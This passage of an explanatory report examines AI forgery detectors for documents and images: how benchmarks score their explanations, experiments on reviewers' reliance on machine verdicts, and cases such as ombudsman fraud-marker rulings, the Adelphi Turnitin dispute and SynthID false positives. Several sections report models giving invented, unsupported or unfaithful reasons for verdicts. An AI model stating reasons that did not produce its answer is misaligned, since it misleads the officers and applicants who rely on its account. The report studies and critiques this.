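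*DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does reward the explanation, but with a weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.75 for the verdict and location and 0.15 for the format. Its model works in six stages: it gathers background knowledge and reads the text, looks for visual faults, looks for contradictions, compares the two sets of findings, locates the altered text and writes a report. In one example, anyone can check the reason with a calculator, because the baseball card lists 135 hits in 480 attempts, an average of .281, but gives the average as .381.

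*LogicLens* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by most of the same team, describes the same six stages and the same weights. It also reports the same number of images (5,397) and the same headline gains over other systems, so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence.

DocShield's developers score an explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation of the same image. A separate program converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how similar the lists are. An explanation can score well because its language resembles the reference, even if it gets an important detail wrong. "The opening balance is in a different font" and "The closing balance is in a different font" would probably get nearly the same score, although an officer relying on one of them would check the wrong figure.

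The published results show how little this score depends on finding the forgery. They cover DocShield's own test images and T-SROIE, a collection of altered receipts:

| System | Test images | Correct verdicts | Overlap with the true edit | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DocShield's own | 78.7% | 5.3% | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T-SROIE | 99.9% | 0.2% | 79.8 |
| DocShield | DocShield's own | 91.4% | 32.4% | 85.0 |
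| DocShield | T-SROIE | 98.8% | 9.1% | 84.9 |

On the receipts, Gemini almost never marked the altered text, yet its explanations scored higher than on the other images. DocShield's overlap with the altered text fell by more than two thirds, but its explanation score hardly changed. The nearly perfect verdicts on T-SROIE aren't reassuring either. Qu and colleagues point out that the collection contains no genuine images, so false rejections can't lower the score.

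The reference explanations came largely from models. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted those for DocShield from images with the altered regions highlighted, and other models restructured and reviewed the drafts. For TextShield-R1, GPT-4o wrote the references and people corrected them. Qu and colleagues score explanations by how close they are in meaning to the reference and by the words and phrases they share with it. When GPT-4o had to judge the test images itself, its explanations scored 19.4, compared with 58.8 for TextShield-R1. But GPT-4o classified only 51.7% of those images correctly, and an explanation of a wrong verdict will differ from the reference. Its low score therefore reflects wrong verdicts as well as bad reasoning, and perhaps differences in style.

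### The GenText-Forensics challenge

The 2026 GenText-Forensics challenge, a competition at a multimedia conference, scores four parts of a system's answer separately. Koltsov and colleagues, who came third, describe the scores:

| Part | How the challenge scores it |
|---|---|
| Detection | F-score for the verdicts |
| Localisation | Overlap with the altered pixels, averaged with an F-score for those pixels |
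| Explanation | Similarity to a reference text, word by word |
| Report | Ratings by a multimodal model for factuality, reasoning and completeness |

Separating the scores lets readers see when one of them isn't working. Koltsov and colleagues tried eight versions of their system on 100 documents. For explanation, the four without special training all scored 0.86 and the four with it all scored 0.88. One of the first four got 0.86 even though, according to the team, it gave "no usable explanation", and its localisation score was 0.22 when the other three scored between 0.51 and 0.55. The word-by-word measure pairs each word with the most similar word in the reference, and forensic reports tend to use the same vocabulary whatever they conclude.

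The scores from the model that rated the reports separated the versions more clearly, ranging from 51.6 to 70.5 out of 100. However, the challenge used Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, the same model that the team had adapted to write its reports. The judge may therefore give higher scores to reports written in the style of such models, even when a person would find them unconvincing.

Reasoning before writing the report made little difference to the scores. A trained version that wrote its report immediately, and had to keep every region the detector had marked, scored 0.798 overall. The final system, which reasoned in several stages first, scored 0.810, and a gap that small on 100 documents could be due to chance. Among the untrained versions, the one that wrote its report immediately scored higher, at 0.764 against 0.721. A long chain of reasoning above a report is therefore weak evidence that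 the system needed the reasoning to reach its conclusion.

### Reasons written with the answer in hand

The models in this entry learned their reasoning from a teacher model that was given the correct answers. Koltsov and colleagues instructed the teacher to stay faithful to the correct report, and an automatic check discarded any example that didn't reproduce it. The check would therefore have discarded even honest reasoning if it led to a different conclusion.

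The training raised the final system's report score from 56.8 to 70.5. But some of the teacher's arguments may have cited evidence that nobody could find in the image without being told where to look. If so, the smaller models would have learned to make the same kind of claim without such evidence.

Zhou and colleagues investigated this problem in forged faces. Labels in their field usually record how somebody made a forgery. If a program replaced the lower half of a face, the label may mention a blended jawline, even if the picture is too small or too compressed to show a seam. When Zhou and colleagues inspected samples from nine collections, they could see evidence for only 21% to 52% of the clues in the labels. A model that learns to repeat all the clues therefore often learns to describe things the picture doesn't show.

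The researchers then counted how often a correct verdict came with at least one unsupported clue. A clue counted as unsupported if it was false, if nobody could verify it at the picture's resolution, or if it was too vague to locate, such as "the image looks unnatural". A model labelled the clues, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges 87.4% of the time. Across four collections, 36% to 72% of the correct verdicts from ten existing systems included an unsupported clue. PATE-Forensics, one of the best of these systems, got 98.9% of its verdicts right on one collection, but 36.4% of those correct verdicts included an unsupported clue.

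Longer explanations contain more clues, so they have more chances to fail. When Zhou and colleagues kept one random clue from each explanation, the failure rate for existing systems fell to between 26% and 57%. A larger teacher model didn't solve the problem. With the usual training method and a teacher of 38 billion parameters, the failure rate on one dataset was still 54.1%.

Their own method checks each clue before the model learns from it. It gives little weight to clues that the teacher can predict only when it sees them in the label, and to clues whose probability barely changes in the deletion test. This reduced the rate of correct verdicts with an unsupported clue to 22–27%, or to 12–15% when each explanation had only one clue. The verdicts did not become less accurate.

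Even a supported clue may not be the one the model used. Everyone may be able to see the seam along the jaw, although the model reached its verdict from the eyes. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test documents, where the rates could be higher or lower. A wrong sum is visible in any legible scan, but an explanation that mentions compression or noise may describe something no reader can see.

### Invented evidence and wrong verdicts

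Writing out reasons can also make the verdicts worse. *ForgeryVCR* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a model on eight collections of photographs. The version that answered directly was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the version that first described the evidence in words. Accuracy rose to 82.6% when the model could instead consult images from forensic tools, which make differences in compression, noise and frequency visible. Adding written reasoning to those images lowered accuracy to 77.1%.

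Wang and colleagues then had another multimodal model grade the written reasoning on a larger set that included a ninth collection. The grading model flagged the reasoning as invented or incoherent in 9,881 of 25,588 cases, or 39%. On the flagged photographs, the version with written reasoning was right 51.1% of the time, and the version without it was right 61.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that removing the written reasoning prevents errors.

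The comparison exaggerates the harm because it includes only photographs on which the written reasoning went wrong. On the rest, the version with written reasoning was right about 99% of the time and the version without it about 96%, if every photograph counts equally in the published averages. Over the whole set, the version without written reasoning leads by only 1.7 percentage points (82.4% against 80.7%).

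The 99% figure would be very useful if it held in practice, because a verdict with sound reasoning would almost always be right. That depends on whether the grading model had the correct verdicts. If it did, it may have marked reasoning as unsound simply because the verdict was wrong. A lender would need a test in which the grader has only the document and the explanation, as the lender's staff would.

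Written reasons can also hide how uncertain a verdict is. Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026), in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, trained a detector to write a reason before its verdict, rewarding it only for the correct label and format. The average AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine items, rose from 93.32% to 93.50%, a difference too small to be conclusive. When the detector wrote a reason first, its probability of a fake was almost always close to 0% or 100%, so the probability no longer showed which cases were borderline.

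Hopf and colleagues therefore measured the detector's performance by having it answer directly. A commercial product could do the same and generate the reason in a separate run. Customers would see a meaningful score beside a fluent reason, but the score could not have been based on that reason.

### What a location adds

The best argument for explanations concerns the location of an edit, because researchers who made the forgery can compare the region a system marks with the region they altered. They usually divide the area where the two regions overlap by the total area the two cover. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by half its width, score one third. DocShield averages about the same on its own images, at 32.4%, which would often be enough to lead an officer to the right line.

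TextShield-R1 reached an overlap of 57.8%, compared with 18.2% for its base model after ordinary training on the same images. On languages absent from the training images, TextShield-R1 reached 40.6% and the base model 25.5%. Part of the gain came from a separate text-reading program, which replaces the model's rough box with an exact one around the same words. Without this step, the overlap was 42.7%. The explanation score was 58.8 either way, so the step gives the officer a better location but doesn't improve the written reason.

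Some results suggest that looking for the right evidence also improves verdicts. DocShield's F-score for detection fell from 93.2% to 91.2% without the reward for verdicts and locations, to 88.7% without the search for visual faults, and to 81.2% without the search for contradictions. Both kinds of evidence therefore seem to matter to the system overall, but these scores can't show which kind produced a particular verdict. In tests by Koltsov and colleagues, a language model that filtered the detector's marks raised the overlap from 64.0% to 66.7%, whereas filters that examined only the image lowered it to 61.1%. The team thinks deciding whether a mark is genuine often requires reading the surrounding text.

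These gains are useful to a buyer because he can test them. A lender can alter one figure in each of 50 of his own statements and count how often the software marks the altered figure. He has no comparable test for the explanation of a "genuine" verdict, which can only be that the system found nothing wrong. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that DocShield misses flawless forgeries with consistent contents, and its explanation for those would be as reassuring as for a genuine document.

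### Checking one stated reason

Suppose the lender's software marks an applicant's payslip "forged" and gives the reason "The total is in a different font". The officer has the original PDF and can check the claim in three steps.

He first inspects the font data with a program that shows which font each piece of text uses. PDF software often puts six random letters and a plus sign before a font's name to show that the file contains only some of the font's characters. Two names that differ only in those letters can refer to the same typeface, so he should compare the rest of each name and the shapes of the digits. A scanned payslip has no font data for the printed figures, so he can only compare enlarged digits.

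He then compares the file with a genuine payslip from the same payroll system and period, obtained directly from the employer. This step would have shown that the shading the loan reviewers blamed on savings statements was ordinary. Several specimens are better than one, but even 20 can't settle the matter. If 14% of the employer's genuine payslips had a total in a different font, a random sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.86 to the power of 20).

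The last step tests faithfulness. The tester changes the total to the ordinary font without changing the amount, then submits the copy to the software. Saving an edited file alters its metadata and perhaps its revision history, so the tester also submits a control copy, made by using the same program to replace the total with an identical one in its original font. The tester should submit both copies in the vendor's test environment, because a live system might record them as two more forged payslips from the applicant.

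Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, used a similar comparison to test whether Gemini recognises images from Google's generators by their invisible watermark. Gemini's accuracy was 10% lower on watermarked images than on clean ones, so the watermark evidently didn't help. They also gave each model the same ten images five times to see whether its reasons stayed the same.

| Step | Result | What it proves |
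|---|---|---|
| Font data | The total uses the same font as the other figures | The stated reason is false, though the payslip may still be forged |
| Font data | The total uses a different font | The stated reason is true, but it may be normal for this employer |
| Genuine specimens | They show the same difference | The employer's system produces it, so it is not evidence of forgery |
| Genuine specimens | They show no difference | The payslip is unusual, but the cause could be a new template or a program that replaced a missing font |
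| Corrected copy | Its verdict changes to "genuine" and the control's doesn't | The font contributed to the verdict |
| Corrected copy | Neither verdict changes | The font alone did not decide the verdict |
| Corrected copy | Both verdicts change | The editing itself affected the software, so the test is inconclusive |

If neither verdict changes, the font may still have contributed. With a threshold of 0.5, correcting the font might lower the score from 0.98 to 0.55 and leave the verdict at "forged". The tester should therefore ask the vendor for the scores. He can also reverse the experiment by setting the total on a genuine specimen in the wrong font, again with a control copy, to see whether that alone makes the software reject it.

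The result of the last step also affects how the officer should combine the evidence. Suppose he has confirmed that the font is unusual and thinks this is ten times as likely in a forgery as in a genuine payslip. Suppose also that the "forged" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the verdict came entirely from the font, he has only one piece of evidence and should not multiply the two numbers to get 90. If the font played no part, the stated reason was unfaithful, but the verdict may add to what he found in the file.

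## Experiments on people who are shown a machine verdict

A lender may have an officer review the software's verdicts to catch its mistakes. The review helps only if he disagrees with the software when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. Refusing an honest applicant because of a mistaken "forged" verdict is an error of commission, while overlooking a forgery because the software passed it is an error of omission. An officer can also make a mistake by overruling a correct verdict.

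Controlled experiments on verdicts about documents are scarce. Ren and colleagues gave loan reviewers forged statements but no machine verdict, so their results can't show how a verdict would have changed the reviewers' judgement. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* comes closer, because its border guards looked for passport photographs that blend two people's faces. It reports that combining an algorithm's output with an examiner's judgement can work better than either alone. But a formula merged the two separate judgements, so the result doesn't show what guards do after seeing the algorithm's answer. Evidence on that comes mainly from experiments with faces, fingerprints and videos.

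### Labels on pairs of faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed one person or two. A control group saw only the photographs. Everyone else also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and believed that a computer or another human had made that decision. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels contained no information about the right answer. The results exclude 33 volunteers who misjudged pictures of celebrities:

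| Label | Different people judged "same" | Same person judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

If the volunteers had been checking passports, a mistaken "same person" label would have led them to accept 25 in 100 impostors instead of 19. A mistaken "different people" label would have led them to turn away 34 in 100 genuine travellers instead of 30.

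The volunteers could tell matching faces from non-matching ones about as well with the labels as without them. The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before the volunteers answered "same", much like moving a detector's threshold. Telling reviewers to pay more attention may therefore address the wrong problem. The average shift was 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale of certainty. Howard and colleagues describe the change as a full step, but that applies only near the middle of the scale.

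The supposed source of the label made almost no difference. Switching the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when volunteers thought it came from a computer and 8.3 points when they thought it came from a human. This was despite more volunteers distrusting other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). A colleague's note that a statement "looks forged" could therefore bias the officer as much as the software does.

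Howard and colleagues partly repeated an experiment from Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), in which an invented algorithm labelled 60% of the face pairs correctly and 20% wrongly, and left the rest unresolved. Hua, Hancock and Carragher report in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) that people followed the labels despite being instructed to ignore them.

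### Advice that is usually right

Random labels can only reduce people's accuracy or leave it unchanged, but a lender buys software expecting it to be right most of the time. Hua and colleagues therefore simulated a face-matching system that was right on 92.3% of pairs and told their 129 participants this figure. The participants, all members of the public, saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and answered. They then saw the system's decision, but not the faces again, and could change their answers.

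Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's decisions. Copying the system every time would have raised it to 92.3%, about twice the improvement. Participants rejected many of the system's correct decisions and accepted some wrong ones. The system was wrong on six pairs per person, or 774 trials in all, and in 138 of those the participant changed a correct first answer to agree with it.

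People gave way mostly when they were unsure:

| Confidence in first answer | Changed to match a correct decision | Changed to match a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

These percentages include trials where the participant and the system already agreed, so they understate how often people switched to the system's answer when the two disagreed. About a quarter of the first answers that people marked "definitely" were wrong, so their confidence was a weak guide here, although relying on it was reasonable.

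In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), 9,492 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, in which a neural network had altered or replaced a face. Each person moved a slider to show their confidence, saw a detector's estimated probability and could then move the slider again. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports their accuracy as 66% before they saw the estimate and 73% afterwards. It lists the detector alone at 65%, so people who saw the estimate appear more accurate than either unassisted people or the detector.

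However, the detector's 65% accuracy was measured on 4,000 competition videos. Groh and colleagues report that it was right 80% of the time on the sample that people watched. The average assisted viewer therefore did worse than the detector on the same videos. Groh and colleagues also say that people who have access to the detector's predictions are more accurate than either people or the detector alone. That advantage seems to depend on pooling many people's answers, which a bank with one officer per file can't do.

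Wrong predictions often lowered people's accuracy, and the detector made some of its worst mistakes with great confidence, giving a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% probability of being fake and one of Vladimir Putin 8%. Most people did better than the detector on the videos of these leaders, perhaps because they knew something about the men, while the detector examined only faces. An officer who has seen a hundred payslips from the same employer may have a similar advantage over the software.

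Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, also tested useless advice, which was right exactly half the time. Their 295 participants judged 80 faces as real or synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from AI or from people. Their answers matched the AI guidance on 48.4 faces on average and the human guidance on 46.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who ignored the guidance would have matched it on about 40.

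Participants agreed with correct guidance on about 13 more faces than with incorrect guidance. This doesn't show that anyone recognised bad advice, although Pearson and colleagues take it as a sign that people used the guidance strategically. A simpler explanation is that participants often judged the faces correctly on their own. In an earlier study, people without guidance got about 72% of these faces right. Someone with that success rate who never read the guidance would agree with about 29 of the 40 correct labels and 11 of the 40 incorrect ones, a difference of 18.

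Among people who received AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. There was no such link between trust in humans and performance among people who received human guidance. The correlation doesn't show that making officers more sceptical of AI would improve their judgement.

### Fingerprint examiners in their daily work

These participants all knew they were in a study, and few had any professional stake in the answers. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested 23 qualified fingerprint examiners without their knowledge by mixing the test into their normal casework. AFIS is software that searches a database for prints resembling a mark from a crime scene and returns a ranked list of candidates. The examiners had to compare the mark with every candidate,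 even if they found a match early in the list.

Dror and Wertheim used 160 marks, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. They left the true match out of most lists and put it at or near the top or bottom of the rest. This gave them 55,200 comparisons, 1,832 of them with the true match.

The examiners missed the true match in 26.2% of cases when it was at the top of the ranking and 26.3% when it was at the bottom. The rates in between were 28.3% and 31.3%, and the differences in these overall rates could be due to chance. But the ranking changed how the examiners worked. They spent longer on the match when it was at the top, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss it lower down.

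False identifications were rare but clustered near the top of the list. The examiners made 49, or 12 after Dror and Wertheim removed those that looked like clerical slips. Since AFIS puts the most similar prints first, the wrong candidates at the top may simply have been the hardest to distinguish from the mark. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these mistakes occurred when the true match was further down the same list. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because an examiner can mistake a close lookalike for the true match before he reaches the real one. Also, only four such mistakes occurred in the longer lists, and all four were among the possible slips that were removed.

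Two further experiments changed the similarity scores that AFIS displays beside the candidates. Spreading the scores further apart had no detectable overall effect on misses in either experiment. Shuffling the candidates increased misses in one experiment but not the other.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

An explanation can raise an officer's overall accuracy and still make him worse at catching the software's errors. Suppose the software is right about 90 statements out of 100 and the officer agrees with 70% of its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. He then decides 66 cases correctly: 63 by agreeing with correct verdicts and three by rejecting wrong ones. If fluent explanations raise his agreement to 80% for both correct and wrong verdicts, he decides 74 cases correctly but catches only two of the software's ten mistakes. Reporting only overall accuracy in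 an experiment would make the explanations look successful, because it would leave out the drop in errors caught.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, research on AI-assisted decisions has found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. If this holds for documents, an explanation such as "the transactions don't add up to the closing balance" should help an officer, because he can do the sum. "The compression around the balance is inconsistent" would probably only make him more likely to agree with the verdict. These predictions need to be tested with document reviewers before they can be treated as established.

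*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions made with only an AI recommendation to those made with a recommendation and information about its fairness. The 48 participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the fairness information and 56.6% with it. Given the published statistics, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about seven percentage points to a rise of two. The measure also counted agreement regardless of whether the AI was right, so even a clear fall wouldn't have shown that people had become better at rejecting its mistakes.

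*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that some people reject a machine's accusations even when they are justified. A verdict of "forged" is also an accusation, so a reviewer might accept a forged document because he doesn't want to call a customer dishonest. Whether he tends to follow or reject the software's verdict may depend on what the verdict is, so an experiment on documents should measure responses to "forged" and "genuine" separately.

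### Procedures that might reduce over-reliance

A common proposal is to make the officer record his own judgement before he sees the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since participants in both Hua's and Groh's experiments judged first and still became less accurate when the machine was wrong. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the machine's answer first, so the results can't show how many errors the procedure prevented. Groh's recruited participants spent a median of 22 seconds on their first answer and three seconds deciding whether to change it, which suggests that few of them reconsidered the video in any depth.

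Recording the first judgement also preserves an opinion that the software hasn't influenced. The lender can then send disagreements to a second reviewer, or combine the human and machine judgements by a fixed rule. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work in which statistically combining independent human and machine decisions produced better results than either alone.

Hiding the verdict stops it from influencing people, but also withholds any information it carries. In Howard's experiment no information would have been lost, because the labels were random. In Hua's, accuracy would have been 13.6 percentage points lower. The fingerprint experiments suggest that hiding only the score might achieve little if the verdict or ranking stays visible. Dror and Wertheim point out that laboratories could easily shuffle AFIS lists, but consider it premature to recommend this, because the ranking may help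 examiners more than it biases them.

Showing the machine's uncertainty might help reviewers decide when to disagree. Groh's participants saw a probability instead of a bare label, but no group saw the label alone, so the benefit of the probability is unknown. It would not have helped with Kim and Putin, where the detector was wrong with high confidence. Hua's participants knew the system's average accuracy, but that is not enough to decide when to disagree either.

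Some evidence supports giving reviewers more time. When Hua's system was wrong, seeing its decision reduced accuracy by 31% of its starting level among people who had seen the faces for 10 seconds, and by about 45% among those who had seen them for 2 or 5 seconds. But the system made only two errors at each viewing time, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Some employers plant known errors in the workload to keep reviewers alert, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scans. No one has tested whether this makes people better at rejecting wrong verdicts on documents. Dror and Wertheim planted known matches in real casework, which let them measure how often examiners missed one. They didn't compare examiners who expected planted cases with others who didn't, so their experiment doesn't show whether planting prevents errors.

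### What carries over to documents

Machine verdicts probably sway people who check documents too, since people moved towards the machine's answer with faces and videos, and its ranking changed how experts examined fingerprints. The size of the effect is much less certain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field. A loan officer who must justify his decisions may therefore be harder to sway than these experiments suggest.

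But professional status alone does not guarantee better performance. In White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers chose among candidates that an algorithm had selected from a database, as they did in their daily work. They performed no better than students.

The share of fakes also differs. Half of the videos and synthetic-face trials were fake, whereas a lender might receive one forged statement in 20. If the software is usually right, an officer can go for weeks without a reason to disagree and may stop looking for one. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure whether this happens in an office.

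The biggest difference between these experiments and a loan officer's work is that the participants had little information besides the picture and the machine's answer. Hua's participants couldn't look at the faces again. A loan officer can reopen the file, compare it with a genuine statement or ring the bank, and these checks could protect him from a wrong verdict far better than looking more closely at the page. But they help only if he does them before he decides, and if he finds the verdict persuasive, he may think he doesn't need to.

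## Reported cases of verdicts in use

### Rejected bank documents

A call to the issuing bank can clear an honest applicant, but only if the lender follows up on what the bank says. Principality Building Society contacted Mr R's bank but reported him to Cifas without asking why the balances differed. Cifas members must have clear and rigorous evidence of fraud before they record a marker. In late 2024 the Financial Ombudsman Service decided that the mismatch did not meet this standard and that Principality should have looked for an innocent explanation.

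Principality didn't tell Mr R about the marker. He found out when his bank gave him notice that it was closing his account, even though the bank's own records could have cleared him. The bank later said it would have kept the account open if it had known the facts. An investigator at the ombudsman service also sided with Principality before an ombudsman obtained the full statements. By then Mr R had spent about two years trying to get the marker removed. He received £1,000 in compensation but had to pay about £1,900 in solicitors' fees himself. Cifas has since told its members that a check like Principality's isn't enough on its own to justify a marker.

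Obtaining the original statements from the bank can also confirm an accusation. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5951161* concerns a customer whom MPowered Mortgages reported for altering his bank statements. When the ombudsman compared them with the originals, the dates and amounts matched but several payees didn't. For example, a card payment to a gambling website had become a contactless payment to a supermarket. The customer suggested that a fault in PDF conversion had corrupted the file. The ombudsman could judge this explanation because he knew exactly which words differed. He said such a fault might leave gaps or garbled text, but was unlikely to change a few scattered payees and leave everything around them intact.

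MPowered hadn't told its customer about the report or the evidence either. The ombudsman accepted this because the evidence was clear, and said that a lender with ambiguous evidence should investigate further, if necessary by asking the customer. The weakness of this rule is that the lender decides whether its own evidence is ambiguous, and Principality thought its mismatch was clear enough.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6308078*, HSBC recorded a fraud marker against a current account applicant and explained that it believed his driving licence was fraudulent. An investigator checked with the DVLA, the agency that issues British licences, and was satisfied that it was genuine. HSBC agreed to remove the marker, then changed its mind and produced evidence that the man had applied under two other names. The ombudsman let the marker stand in 2026 because the man had probably concealed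 those names. If the investigator had never learned which document HSBC doubted, he couldn't have separated the question of whether the licence was genuine from the question of whether the applicant was honest.

Virgin Money's lost record caused problems for both the bank and its customer. The bank told him that the marker was a mistake, then that it wasn't, and finally removed it. He estimated his losses at about £125,000. The Financial Ombudsman Service awarded him £250, because other lenders might have refused him anyway and some had made him mortgage offers while the marker was in place.

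None of these four decisions specifies whether software made the original finding. Software did play a part in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6043002*, where the automated application system of Zopa, a digital bank, rejected two photographs of a customer's passport. She has dyspraxia, which affects her coordination, and had no other identity document. A relative had helped her take one of the photographs. The ombudsman considered the bank's position reasonable. Zopa's system hadn't classified the passport as a forgery, but failure to read a genuine document may exclude its owner just as effectively as a finding of forgery.

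A plain reason would sometimes let the customer fix the problem at once. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5628129*, Santander refused a credit card applicant's council tax bill and bank statement because they didn't show his full name. Its staff failed to explain this clearly when he rang, and he kept sending documents that didn't meet the bank's rules. The ombudsman agreed with the refusal but awarded him £50 for the missing explanation.

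### A student's essay

In autumn 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay on Christianity and Islam. He had worked on it with a tutor from a university programme for students with disabilities. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. According to Newsday, the professor's grounds included a verdict from Turnitin, a program many universities use, that the essay was 100% AI-generated. The professor also wrote that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. He and Newby disagreed about whether Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing program, or had only mentioned a tutor's help with his grammar.

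The professor's report accusing Newby of using AI gave no details of how the software had arrived at its score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newby therefore had no particular sentence or feature to defend. He put the essay through two other detectors, and both labelled it human-written. The university's academic integrity officer nevertheless found against him and sent him to a workshop on plagiarism. A second finding against him could have led to suspension or expulsion. The same officer rejected Newby's appeal.

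LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, suggests that the score escaped scrutiny because the professor and the integrity officer could each believe somebody else had checked it. The professor later indicated in an email to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to evaluate the matter independently. The integrity officer rejected the appeal on the ground that a group of faculty members had already found the professor's evidence sufficient.

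Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber called Adelphi's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* describes the ruling only as a refusal to dismiss the lawsuit, but LCW and Newsday report the order. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

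The judge objected to how Adelphi had handled the case. The university had ignored the results from the other two detectors, let one person decide both the accusation and the appeal, and denied Newby the adviser its own rules promised. The reported ruling doesn't settle whether Turnitin's software is accurate or who wrote the essay, so it is weak evidence about the detector.

The two favourable results don't settle who wrote the essay either. Like Turnitin's, they came without reasons, and a detector that labelled nearly every essay human-written would have cleared Newby whether or not he had used AI. But the three programs couldn't all be right, and that alone should have stopped the university from treating one of them as reliable in this case. The 100% figure may also have sounded more certain than it was, because it is the share of the essay that the software attributed to AI, not the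 probability that the attribution is correct. Newby's drafts, or his tutor's account of how he wrote the essay, would have been better evidence than any of the scores.

Adelphi told the court that Turnitin was reliable and accurate, and that the professor had also relied on ten years of full-time teaching. Turnitin's spokeswoman said that its software should not be an educator's only tool. The professor had other grounds, but most were impressions of style. Seeing a score of 100% may make an essay's style seem more suspicious, much as the volunteers in Howard's experiment judged faces differently after seeing a label.

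### Photographs with an invisible watermark

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. SynthID is a watermark, a pattern that Google's generative models add to the images, sound, video and text they produce. People can't perceive it, but Google's software can detect it. OpenAI and some other companies use it too.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tried the tool on pictures that politicians had posted. The tool classified five apparently real photographs as "made or edited with Google AI". One showed a Welsh candidate holding posters with her supporters, and another showed an MP's guide dog. In all five cases the politicians or their staff said they hadn't used AI, although one councillor added that he hadn't edited his picture "knowingly". Full Fact calls the results only "likely" false positives because it can't rule out that somebody unwittingly used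 AI for a small change such as brightening. If somebody did, the verdict was literally correct, but it would still mislead anyone who took it to mean the scene was invented.

These were photographs, but a lender could upload a picture of a payslip to the same tool. A watermark should be better evidence than a guess based on pixels, because the program that made the image put it there on purpose. But the user can't see the watermark and has to trust the software that reports it. Unlike a digital signature, Google's SynthID watermark has to survive ordinary changes to an image, so Google must decide how faint a trace counts. Google told Full Fact that a threshold that catches more altered AI images also risks flagging some images that never had a watermark. A user who reads "made or edited with Google AI" doesn't learn how strong the trace was or what threshold Google used.

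Journalists have a version of the tool that provides more information, including a confidence rating and a heat map of where it detected the watermark, but this didn't help much. For the councillor's photograph of supporters in a car park, it gave "high confidence" that AI had been used and highlighted the trees in the background. On the picture of the guide dog, it marked a patch of grass. Neither area contained anything a person would have wanted to fake, and the people who posted the pictures couldn't refute a claim about those areas.

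Google replied that people who check images without any prior suspicion are more likely to come across a false positive. This is true because most of the images they check are real. The software flags real photographs at the same rate whether or not the photographer is honest, but a person who checks thousands of ordinary ones will get more false alarms, and a larger share of his alarms will be false. Google recommends combining the result with other evidence, which is good advice for a fact-checker but offers little protection to a politician whose opponents run every photograph she has posted through the tool and publish only the one it flags.

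On 15 October, a few days after Full Fact first contacted Google, the company changed the detector. It now classified all five pictures as "Unsure", with a note that somebody might have used AI for a very small edit or tampered with the image. Google said this category was for faint or ambiguous signs. The photographs had not changed, including the one that the journalists' version had rated "high confidence". The new wording is more cautious, but it still leaves an honest photographer under some suspicion.

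After the update, Full Fact found that the tool still returned "made or edited with Google AI" for a photograph of a care home visit posted by the MP Órfhlaith Begley, who said there was no AI in it. Full Fact continues to use SynthID and credits it with identifying many AI-generated images correctly.

### Detectors that sell a remedy

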